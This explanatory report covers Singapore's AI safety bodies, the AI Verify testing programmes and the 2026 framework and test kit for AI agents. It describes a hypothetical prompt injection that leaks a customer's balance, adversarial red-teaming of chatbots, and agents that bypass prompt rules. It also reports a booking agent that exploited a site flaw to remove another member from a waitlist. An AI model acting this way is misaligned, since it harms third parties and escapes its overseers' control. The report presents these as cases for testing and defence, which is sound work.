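# Singapore's AI safety and assurance agenda, and why it persisted

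## Singapore's AI safety bodies and the terms they use

Since 2022 Singapore has built a small group of public bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, fund research on making them safe and write guidance for the companies that use them. One of these, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, dates from May 2024, when several governments were setting up AI safety institutes. In 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singapore kept the word "safety" and expanded its programme. In October 2026 it announced a test kit, a first batch of accredited testing firms and a cybersecurity taskforce, all under the heading of AI safety, as AsiaOne reported in *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The puzzle is why a small trading state kept a safety framing, describing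 and justifying its oversight of AI as preventing harm from AI systems, when larger states moved toward national security or competitiveness.

### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024, is responsible for AI policy. In a reply to a parliamentary question about the new name, MDDI (2024) cited the government's growing digital agenda and an October 2023 merger that joined the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group to the ministry's own digital functions. When the European Union's AI Office began cooperating with Singapore's institute in November 2024, MDDI signed the arrangement for Singapore, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024).

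Most of the work runs through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under the ministry. In *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*, on a bill about IMDA's powers, Tan (2026) told Parliament that two older authorities merged in 2016 to form IMDA as the "single regulator and industry developer" for telecommunications and media. IMDA also writes in its *Mission, Vision and Core Values* that it "promotes and regulates" the media sector. Both statements concern telecoms and media, where IMDA has statutory powers. It has the same double mandate on AI, but there it has mostly worked through frameworks, test kits and accreditation.

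IMDA, which has a duty to grow the AI industry, sees testing as a way to help it grow. Its chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, told the October 2026 event that the objective was "to help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence". The testing also has some value as national marketing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) counts the new kit among several tools meant to give Singapore a global reputation as a testbed for AI safety. A sceptic would expect an agency with IMDA's duty to test the industry gently, and neither of these aims settles whether the tests are any good. But an agency responsible for both promotion and regulation has little reason to treat safety and growth as rivals, which matters when comparing Singapore with governments that came to see a choice between the two.

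The Digital Trust Centre (DTC), a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University, does the technical research. Josephine Teo, who is still the minister, announced it on 1 June 2022. The official release, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022), put the budget at S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, about 0.2 per cent of the S$25 billion national research plan it came from. The grant started on 1 October 2022. On the centre's *About Us* page, its executive director, Professor Lam Kwok Yan, gives the launch date as 1 November 2022 and says the money covers five years. That averages S$10 million a year, and the funding ends in autumn 2027 unless the funders renew it.

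AI safety was a minor part of the centre's original brief in 2022. Its subject was "trust technologies", which the release defined as tools that help systems with privacy, accountability, identity, integrity, fairness, safety and compliance. The centre was to fund university research, help companies turn research into products, run a sandbox where businesses could test ways of sharing data, and train 100 researchers and engineers. It still lists "a competitive edge through novel intellectual property" among its aims, so competitiveness was part of the mandate before the centre was called a safety institute.

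IMDA designated the DTC as the country's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, as the centre announced in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). This gave an existing centre an additional job. The resulting Singapore AISI has two parents, whose roles the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page sets out. IMDA is the overall government agency: it develops baseline policy and deals with other countries' institutes. The DTC drives the technical work in partnership with IMDA. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas:

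- methods for testing and evaluating AI models;
- safe design, development and deployment;
- "content assurance", which deals with the risks of AI-generated material;
- research to inform governance frameworks.

The S$50 million is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on the institute, because the grant also funds work on privacy and data sharing.

The AI Verify Foundation is the body that works most closely with companies. It is named after AI Verify, a framework and toolkit that organisations use to check an AI system against governance principles. Teo launched the Foundation in June 2023 to draw on the open-source community for testing tools, according to the official text carried in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). It is a non-profit wholly owned by IMDA, according to the Foundation's own *About the Foundation*. However, a client note from the law firm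 Rajah & Tann, *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023), names seven "premier members" who were to set AI Verify's strategic direction and development roadmap: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investor Temasek. Five of the seven were American technology companies, and several of them sell the kind of system that the Foundation's tools are meant to test.

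Some people hold roles in more than one of these bodies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists Lee Wan Sie as the Foundation's executive director. She is also on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, the report on research priorities from the scientists' meetings Singapore convenes, which lists her affiliation as IMDA. IMDA staff filled four of the seven secretariat posts listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The institute, the Foundation and the meetings have separate names and somewhat different outside partners, but all three are tied to IMDA.

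### From 2019 to October 2026

- **January 2019.** Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework, guidance on AI ethics for private companies. It followed an advisory council on the ethical use of AI, which the government had convened in 2018, as Ferenczy (2025) recounts in *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*.
- **June 2022.** Teo announced the Digital Trust Centre.
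- **June 2023.** The AI Verify Foundation opened.
- **May 2024.** The DTC became the AI Safety Institute on 22 May. A finalised governance framework for generative AI followed on 30 May, the date given in the Digital Trust Centre's *News & Events*.
- **February 2025.** IMDA and the Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with outside testing firms.
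- **April and May 2025.** More than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers met on 26 April for the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The Consensus appeared on 8 May, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Three weeks later IMDA presented the pilot's findings and a first starter kit for testing applications, in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025).
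- **January 2026.** A governance framework for AI agents came out. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks of several steps by using tools, with little human supervision. A test kit for applications built on language models came out the same month.
- **May to July 2026.** The second Exchange met on 18 and 19 May, and Teo announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. In June Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft on AI "safety and security", as Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. The second Consensus followed in July.
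- **October 2026.** Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, in CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). On 14 October IMDA released its kit for testing agents and named the first five accredited testers.

Singapore's vocabulary shifted from ethics in the 2019 framework to trust in the 2022 centre. "Safety" has been in the name of a Singaporean AI body only since May 2024, so Singapore has kept the word for about two and a half years.

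### What the terms mean

The most useful definitions are in the glossary of the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which borrows from systems engineering. A specification defines how the system should behave. Verification means giving justifications or guarantees that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation means ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). Assurance is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and it requires verification and validation as well as sound design and implementation. Tegmark and colleagues do not claim that their definitions are better than others. The 2026 edition keeps these four definitions unchanged.

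The ground rules for the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, described in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, required testing by an outside organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application. Assurance in the Singaporean sense is therefore best understood as determining, with evidence others can examine, whether an AI system performs as intended.

The glossary has no entry for "safety" or "security". The opening sentence of the 2025 introduction uses "safe" in passing to mean "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". On that reading, security is part of safety. The same three adjectives appear in the subtitle of the 2026 edition.

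Other parts of the government use these terms differently. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) deals with AI security, which its *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) treats as protecting AI systems from adversarial attacks and other cybersecurity risks. The guidelines themselves treat AI safety as a separate matter, along with fairness and transparency, and leave all three to other controls. The AI Verify Foundation wants testers to shift their attention from the safety of the underlying models to the reliability of finished applications, although the Consensus includes reliability in safety.

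The broad meaning of "safety" helps explain why Singapore has kept the word. In October 2026, IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce to strengthen the telecoms and media sector against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The taskforce is expected to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. Because the government already counts security as part of safety, it can set up such a body without renaming its existing work. The continued use of "safety" is therefore weak evidence that the priorities behind it have stayed the same.

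In the Foundation's 2026 round of cases, the testing firm Vulcan examined an internal chatbot at KBTG, a Thai bank's technology arm, in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A hypothetical chatbot that is similar but serves customers helps show how the terms differ.

A customer asks a bank's chatbot how long she has to dispute a card payment she did not make. The chatbot tells her sixty days, but the limit is fourteen, so she files too late and loses the money. This is a safety failure, because the system did harm through its own error, without an attack. In a second case, a fraudster uploads a document containing hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows them and gives him another customer's balance. This is a security failure, because an adversary caused it. In a third, the chatbot answers correctly and leaks nothing, but it is so slow that customers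 phone the bank anyway, and the bank scraps it after a year. This is a commercial failure, because the bank wasted its money but no customer was harmed.

Under the Consensus's broad meaning of safety, the wrong deadline and the stolen balance are both safety failures. The slow chatbot is not, although one could argue that it isn't "reliable" if it often fails to answer at all. Some cases involve both safety and security. If the chatbot fetches the wrong record and shows a customer somebody else's balance, the harm is the same as in the fraudster's case, even though no fraudster is involved. The Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart have studied a similar problem by testing whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

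Verification alone is not enough. Suppose the bank specifies that the same chatbot must answer only from approved documents. A tester could verify this by asking it a thousand questions and checking every answer against those documents, and the chatbot might pass every check. Validation might then reveal that the documents don't cover scams, which frightened customers write in about most often, so the chatbot would meet its specification but leave those customers without help.

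## Testing applications: AI Verify and the assurance pilot

AI Verify has two parts. The testing framework is a checklist about how a company builds and runs its AI system, and the toolkit is software for testing the system. The framework covers 11 principles of AI governance, including fairness, human oversight and "inclusive growth". The AI Verify Foundation presents it as consistent with frameworks from the European Union, the United States, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

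### From checklist to report

Suppose a lender has trained a model to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals. Its staff begin with the checklist. For each principle, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists outcomes the company should achieve, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the processes took place. One outcome is regular testing for safety and possible harms. For this outcome, the staff would describe how they test the model, record whether they have done so, and point to documents such as test logs.

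Next, the staff run the technical tests by giving the toolkit a file containing the model and a test dataset. The software feeds the data to the model and records the outputs, treating the model as a black box. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the original toolkit had tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the lender, a fairness test might compare how often the model wrongly refuses men and women. An explainability test would estimate which inputs, such as income or age, most influenced the decisions. A robustness test would check whether the decisions hold up when the data contain errors.

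The toolkit then combines the test results and checklist answers in one report, which the lender can show to customers or business partners. Under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, only unmodified reports from the toolkit count as AI Verify reports, so the lender cannot alter an unfavourable chart and still call the document an AI Verify report.

The technical tests in the report templates cover only three of the 11 principles, as the AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* explains. For the other eight, readers rely on the company's own account, and the company may do the whole assessment without an outside tester. A completed checklist is decent evidence that the lender has a procedure for, say, human oversight, but much weaker evidence that the staff who review the model's refusals ever overturn one.

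As released, the original toolkit supported only supervised-learning models, which learn from labelled examples to predict the labels of new cases. It was poorly suited to chatbots because they produce free text, so a tester rarely has a single correct answer to compare with, and because a company that rents its language model from a developer has no model file to upload.

The Foundation later added a version of the checklist for generative AI and a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models and the applications that companies build on them. In a product primer, the AI Verify Foundation (2024) offered users of these applications automated red teaming, benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method) and, again, a standard report. Red teaming looks for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or misbehave.

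To run a Moonshot test, a developer connects the application, picks a risk such as data disclosure, selects another language model as the judge and chooses how many prompts to send. The walkthrough in the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and ends with a grade from A to E. How much an A shows depends on how many prompts the developer chose to send.

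### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

General benchmarks can catch toxic answers or leaked passwords, but a hospital or an airport also has to check for faults specific to its setting. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation set up the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how specialist testers look for those faults. Companies signed up in February 2025, the testers worked in March and April, and the findings came out on 29 May with 17 case studies. The Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that more than 33 companies from 9 geographies and 10 industries took part.

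Seventeen of the participants were deployers, meaning organisations that put an AI application into use or build one for clients, and 16 were testing firms. About half came from Singapore, and the rest from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), some deployers found their own testers and the Foundation matched the others with testers.

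The ground rules required an outside tester and admitted only applications that used language or multimodal models and were live or about to go live. The testers had to run technical tests on the application as a whole. A review of the deployer's procedures, of the kind in the AI Verify checklist, did not count. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served a deployer's own staff or specialists, and twelve had a human in the loop. Only three used a language model to direct an agent, so the pilot mostly covered tools that summarise documents, look things up and answer questions.

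Each deployer decided which risks mattered to it and, with its tester, how to measure them. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of regulations or internal rules followed, at nine each. Five of the cases give an idea of the range:

| Deployer | Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | Drafts emails for wealth managers to send to clients | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts from the same inputs |
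| Changi Airport Group | Chatbot for travellers | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
| MIND Interview | Scores job candidates' interview answers | Bias | Ratio of outcomes between groups, by sex and race |
| Tookitaki | Writes up money-laundering alerts for investigators | Wrong facts | Presence and correctness of names, dates and amounts |
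| Fourtitude | Customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities | Share of adversarial prompts that succeeded |

In the hiring test, the testing firm, Fairly AI, kept the interview answers the same and changed only the sex and race of the invented candidates. It then compared the groups' outcomes and looked for a ratio of at least 80 per cent, a threshold known in American employment practice as the four-fifths rule. If the tool gave a good score to 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women with identical answers, the ratio would be 76 per cent and the tool would fail. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) records that the testers had trouble working out how many runs they needed, because the model's scores varied from one run to the next.

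The main finding was that risks depend on context. An invented fact is more harmful in a clinical summary, where it can injure a patient, than in an internal helpdesk answer, where it wastes an employee's time. Testers therefore rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. They had to write or generate their own test data, which was a serious difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases.

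The pilot's other main finding was that testers need human experts at every stage, to pick the risks, define the measures, label the test data, check the automated judges and interpret the results. An example from the AI Verify Foundation, "faithfulness", shows why software cannot simply take over. This standard measure checks whether an answer agrees with its source documents, but some tools require the documents to support the answer, while others require only that they not contradict it. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a branch opens on Saturdays and the documents don't mention Saturdays, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Someone who knows the business has to decide which definition the bank needs.

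People and language models did most of the judging. One was used in 14 cases and the other in 13, but the report's table and text conflict on which. Language models are quick and cheap, but they can be inconsistent and tend to rate longer answers higher. At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its automated judges matched what the airport wanted.

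Most of the tests were small, with a few hundred cases, partly because the participants spent so much time deciding what to test. Labour was the main cost. For the test of Tookitaki's assistant, the AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) lists about 120 hours of work by the testing firm Resaro and about 30 by Tookitaki. The listed computing and model charges came to roughly S$290, though a sponsor provided some model access for free.

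IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results. This presumably made it easier for companies to join, since few banks would volunteer to show a government agency how often their chatbots make mistakes. The pilot is good evidence about how firms test applications and where they have difficulty, but without the results, it can't show how many of the 17 applications were safe or whether Singaporean companies' products are safer than anyone else's.

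### One case: summarising colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, had built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue, summarises both, and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. The recommendation should follow guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force, an expert group. The application uses a version of Anthropic's Claude on a platform that a Singaporean government team developed.

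According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital worried that the application might extract the wrong facts or give advice that departs from the guidelines. The hospital also doubted its existing automatic check, an open-source score for the quality of summaries. Such a score can give every statement equal weight. A summary that gets everything right except the number of polyps might score well, although a doctor would consider it useless. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person verifying every summary, so it needed a check that agreed with its doctors.

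SoftServe, a consulting firm, designed the test with the hospital. They used about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's experts had written down the correct answers. The hospital changed its prompt so that the application would list eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, in a fixed format that a script could read. SoftServe then made several comparisons:

- the application's facts against the experts' facts;
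- the application's recommendation against the experts' recommendation;
- the application's recommendation against the one that the guidelines, which SoftServe had turned into code, would give for the same facts;
- the facts against each other, so that a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) could not also list the size of the largest one.

The test measured accuracy on each fact and on the recommendation. Ordinary code was enough for scoring because the format was fixed, so no language model acted as judge. The whole exercise took about 30 hours.

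The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe agreed to publish some observations. The application extracted all eight facts at once, which appeared to be significantly less accurate than extracting them one at a time. Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong. This can happen because several criteria may lead to the same advice. If a patient has enough polyps to be brought back early, an error about their size makes no difference, but the same error could change the advice for another patient. A tester who checked only the final recommendation would have missed the fault. SoftServe also found that its own coded version of the guidelines left out a few unusual cases, so the test needed some correction too.

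SoftServe suggested that the hospital's application quote the passage behind each fact and reject facts in which it had low confidence. The test did not give the hospital a reliable estimate of how the application would perform across all its patients, and SoftServe thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones. The hospital evidently found the exercise worthwhile, because it returned in the 2026 round with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines.

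### The Sandbox and the starter kit

Participants in the pilot asked for shared standards, more automation and accreditation for testers, which IMDA began to provide in 2026. The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study. The Foundation admits only applications from which it can learn something new. Despite its name, the Sandbox does not provide a software environment for testing or grant regulatory approval.

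According to the AI Verify Foundation, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies by May 2026. The pilot's 17 cases and the 13 in the latest round add up to 30, so the total seems to include the pilot. If so, the Sandbox added 13 cases in about ten months, a slower pace than the pilot's. The newer applications are more sensitive and include a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people, a hiring agent, and accounting software in which agents do some of the work. In *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, Galvez (2026) took the cases as a sign that companies were shifting their focus from abstract model risks to oversight of systems in use.

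IMDA also turned the pilot's lessons into a starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The consultation draft of May 2025 covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The Straits Times reported that the consultation ran for four weeks, to 25 June, and more than 60 companies responded. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), came out in January 2026 and added bias in decision making as a fifth risk.

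The kit has three steps. The organisation identifies the relevant risks and sets a pass mark for each, runs the tests, and decides whether the results are good enough for release. Testing starts with the output users see, then moves to the application's internal components, such as the filters and the document retrieval system.

An earlier exercise by IMDA, Singapore Airlines and Resaro shows how the two levels of testing fit together. The airline's website has a search assistant that answers travellers' questions from internal documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* reports that the testers put 2,800 questions to it, about two-thirds of them fully synthetic. They split each answer into separate claims and measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supports, and recall is the share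 of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included. If the correct answer has four claims, and the assistant gives three of them and adds one unsupported claim, both figures are 75 per cent.

Those figures don't show whether an error arose because the retrieval system fetched the wrong document or because the language model made something up despite having the right one. Resaro therefore measured retrieval separately and checked whether the claims in each answer came from the retrieved documents. An airline would address the first fault by improving its search and the second by changing the model or its instructions.

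IMDA declined to set a universal pass mark, on the grounds that a medical application needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. This is reasonable, but it means that each organisation sets its own standard for a "pass" under the kit. Two banks could test similar chatbots, accept quite different error rates and both report success. To interpret a pass, a customer would need to see the pass mark, the number of tests and how the testers chose them.

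### What a passed test proves

The number of tests affects how low a failure rate a tester can claim. Suppose the bank's chatbot, which tells customers how long they have to dispute a payment, answers all 300 of a tester's questions correctly. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of getting 300 right in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

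As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the number of trials, provided that none of them failed:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

So even if the hospital's application had scored perfectly on 100 reports, it could still have had an error rate of almost 3 per cent. In the starter kit, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size can find common faults before release, but they cannot rule out a fault that affects one customer in a hundred. A chatbot with 100,000 conversations a month would repeat such a fault about 1,000 times.

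The official guidance understates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence, and IMDA repeated the figure in a footnote to the 2026 kit. But 10,000 prompts would give only about 63 per cent confidence, because a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 tries has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in any particular 10,000. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes about 92,000 prompts, which strengthens Mohiuddin's broader point that brute-force testing is impractical for rare failures.

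The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, but many tests meet neither condition. For Fourtitude's chatbot, the testing firm AIDX applied 10 attack methods to 68 starting prompts to make 680 adversarial cases. Ten variations on one prompt are likely to succeed or fail together, so the 680 cases provide less information than 680 separate questions would.

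At Changi Airport another firm, PRISM Eval, sent the airport's chatbot about 27,000 adversarial prompts. The test could not show that the failure rate in ordinary use was below 1 in 10,000, even though the number of prompts was close to what that would require, because the firm's software kept refining its prompts to provoke bad answers, as ordinary travellers would not. PRISM Eval instead reported the average number of steps it took to get a harmful answer, which is a more suitable measure of resistance to attack. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the industry has no accepted threshold for when a public chatbot is robust enough, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations.

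An automated judge can also be wrong. If it misses one failure in five, 300 clean verdicts put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Any result applies only to the version tested, so if the bank changes its documents or the developer updates the underlying language model, the testers have to start again.

### A reliable application on an unsafe model

Testing the airport's chatbot, however thoroughly, would not establish whether the language model inside it is safe. The model might be able to help someone write malicious software, but the tests could miss this because travellers have no reason to ask for it and the airport's filters might block it. The same model could be used in thousands of other products, some without filters. If each tester examined one product in its normal setting, every product might pass without anyone discovering what the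 model could do. This is a serious objection to relying on application testing, especially for the severe harms that worry many AI safety researchers.

The case of Fourtitude's chatbot offers a little evidence that an application's safeguards can make up for some of its model's weaknesses. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) reports, with disguised figures, that AIDX ran the same tests on the chatbot and its underlying model and found the chatbot safer. The safeguards help Fourtitude's customers, but not the users of another product that has the same model and weaker safeguards.

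The AI Verify Foundation replies that work on model safety is "necessary, but not sufficient", because an application has to work in a particular setting, with its own rules and tolerance for error, and because it combines the model with databases and other software that can fail on their own. The cases support this. A general evaluation of Claude would not have revealed that the hospital's prompt extracted facts badly when it asked for eight at once. General model evaluations also would not reveal that an airport's chatbot turns away travellers with legitimate questions.

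This is a convincing case for application testing, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns harms that appear outside the tested application. The Foundation concedes this by using the word "necessary". Somebody still has to evaluate the models, which the Sandbox explicitly excludes. Most deployers couldn't do it because they rent their models and lack the staff and access. In Singapore, the job falls to the AI Safety Institute and its foreign partners.

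The division of labour also affects how much of this work counts as safety. The Foundation treats safety and reliability as separate when it calls for a shift from model safety to application reliability. But IMDA (2025), in its press release, placed the pilot and the draft kit among efforts to "operationalise AI safety". The consultation draft was about "safety testing", and the final kit's title includes "safety and reliability". A sceptic could call much of the programme ordinary quality control with a more fashionable name. That may be fair for a retail chatbot, but it is less fair for the hospital, where a wrong number in a summary could delay the examination that finds a patient's cancer.

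## Testing AI agents and accrediting the testers

An AI agent sends the email, moves the money or changes the booking itself, whereas a person can still decide not to act on a chatbot's wrong answer. An agent can also reach the right result in a way that harms somebody, so testers have to examine its steps as well as its output. The assurance pilot gave them little practice at this because few of its applications involved agents. Teo (2026), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, recalled that agents had "barely crept into the conversation" at the Paris AI summit a year earlier.

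### Why long tasks are harder to make safe

Suppose that each step of an agent's task is safe 99 per cent of the time, and that a failure at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that the whole task is safe is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps:

| Steps in the task | Whole task safe, if each step is 99% safe | Whole task safe, if each step is 99.9% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
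| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

An agent that acts safely in 99 per cent of its steps would do something unsafe in about 40 per cent of fifty-step tasks. To complete 99 per cent of those tasks safely, it would have to act safely in about 99.98 per cent of its steps.

In practice the steps are rarely independent. One misunderstanding may cause several failures in the same run, so more runs finish without a failure than the table suggests. But an early mistake can also make later steps go wrong. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock. Each later step might look sensible given that figure, so a tester who examined the steps one at a time could miss the problem. IMDA therefore wants organisations to test the whole workflow.

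### The framework for agents

IMDA released the framework in January 2026 and an expanded version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four dimensions are assessing and bounding the risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

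Bounding the risks mostly means limiting what the agent can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. An agent that can only read a database has a small action-space, even if it decides for itself how to search. Organisations should also consider whether they can reverse the agent's actions, since rescheduling a meeting is easier than recalling an email.

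Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, applied this approach to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the safest 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

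Human accountability is harder to arrange. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent when an organisation has many, so it recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. Reviewers may come to trust the agent too readily (automation bias), so IMDA suggests tracking how often they override it and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves 200 requests in a row, at two seconds each, is providing little oversight.

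The technical controls should work even when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. For example, building a manager's approval into the payment system is safer than telling the agent to ask before it releases money.

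IMDA also recommends rolling out agents gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems, and blocked the agents from using a common protocol to connect to outside tools. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies.

End users need to know what the agent can do, which data it can access and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents also need enough training to keep their own skills, partly so they can notice when the agent does the job badly.

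Most of these duties fall on the organisation that deploys the agent. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compared public frameworks from several jurisdictions and classed Singapore's as "strongly downstream", meaning it places responsibility with deployers more than with the developers of the underlying models. Wang works for a company and promotes his own deployer-centred governance model, so he has an interest in finding support for it, but his reading fits the framework's text. A weakness of this approach is that a company that rents an agent from a vendor may have little idea how it works, and IMDA itself lists limited visibility into third-party agents as a risk factor.

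### The test kit and the gym waitlist

IMDA was already developing guidelines for testing agents when the framework came out, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It released them on 14 October 2026 as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. The kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. Chee reported that IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel.

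At the launch, Ng Cher Pong cited several recent incidents. In one, an agent assigned to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A company that supplies such an agent could apply the kit's four steps to this case, using the framework's advice on testing for the details.

To identify the risks, the company would look at what the agent can change and whom a mistake would affect. The agent can alter records on an outside system that the company doesn't control. The obvious risk is that it books the wrong class. A less obvious one is that it gets the customer what they want by changing the booking of another member, who has no connection to the company. In IMDA's terms, this would be an unauthorised action, because nobody gave the agent permission to change that booking.

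The company would then design tests around a realistic copy of a booking site. The class is full, invented members are on the waitlist, and the site has a deliberate flaw that lets one member cancel another's place. The agent gets an ordinary instruction to book the class. It passes if it joins the waitlist or reports that the class is full, without interfering with other members. The testers would vary the wording, the site and the length of the waitlist, and repeat each version because an agent can behave differently on the same task. They would also attempt the forbidden cancellation directly to see whether the company's safeguards block it.

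The logs matter most when the task appears to have succeeded. A tester who saw only the message "You're booked" would record a pass, but the log would show a cancellation under somebody else's membership number. A simple script could search every run for such requests. The agent's recorded reasoning may help explain why it made the cancellation. Clearer information might fix the problem if the agent misread the page and thought the place belonged to its own customer, but if it recognised the other member and removed her anyway, the company needs a firmer restriction on what the agent can do.

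Logs proved useful in this way in a sandbox run by Google and three Singaporean agencies. Testers checked whether an agent that helped people apply for social assistance left out personal details the application didn't need. The agent often included them. Its reasoning logs showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. IMDA notes that knowing the cause of such a mistake allows more specific instructions.

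After release, the booking company would monitor live use and set an alert for any attempt to change another person's record. If the alert went off, the company would stop the agent until someone had looked into it. Monitoring is especially important here because real booking sites have flaws that the testers never thought to copy. A new model or tool would be a reason to run the tests again.

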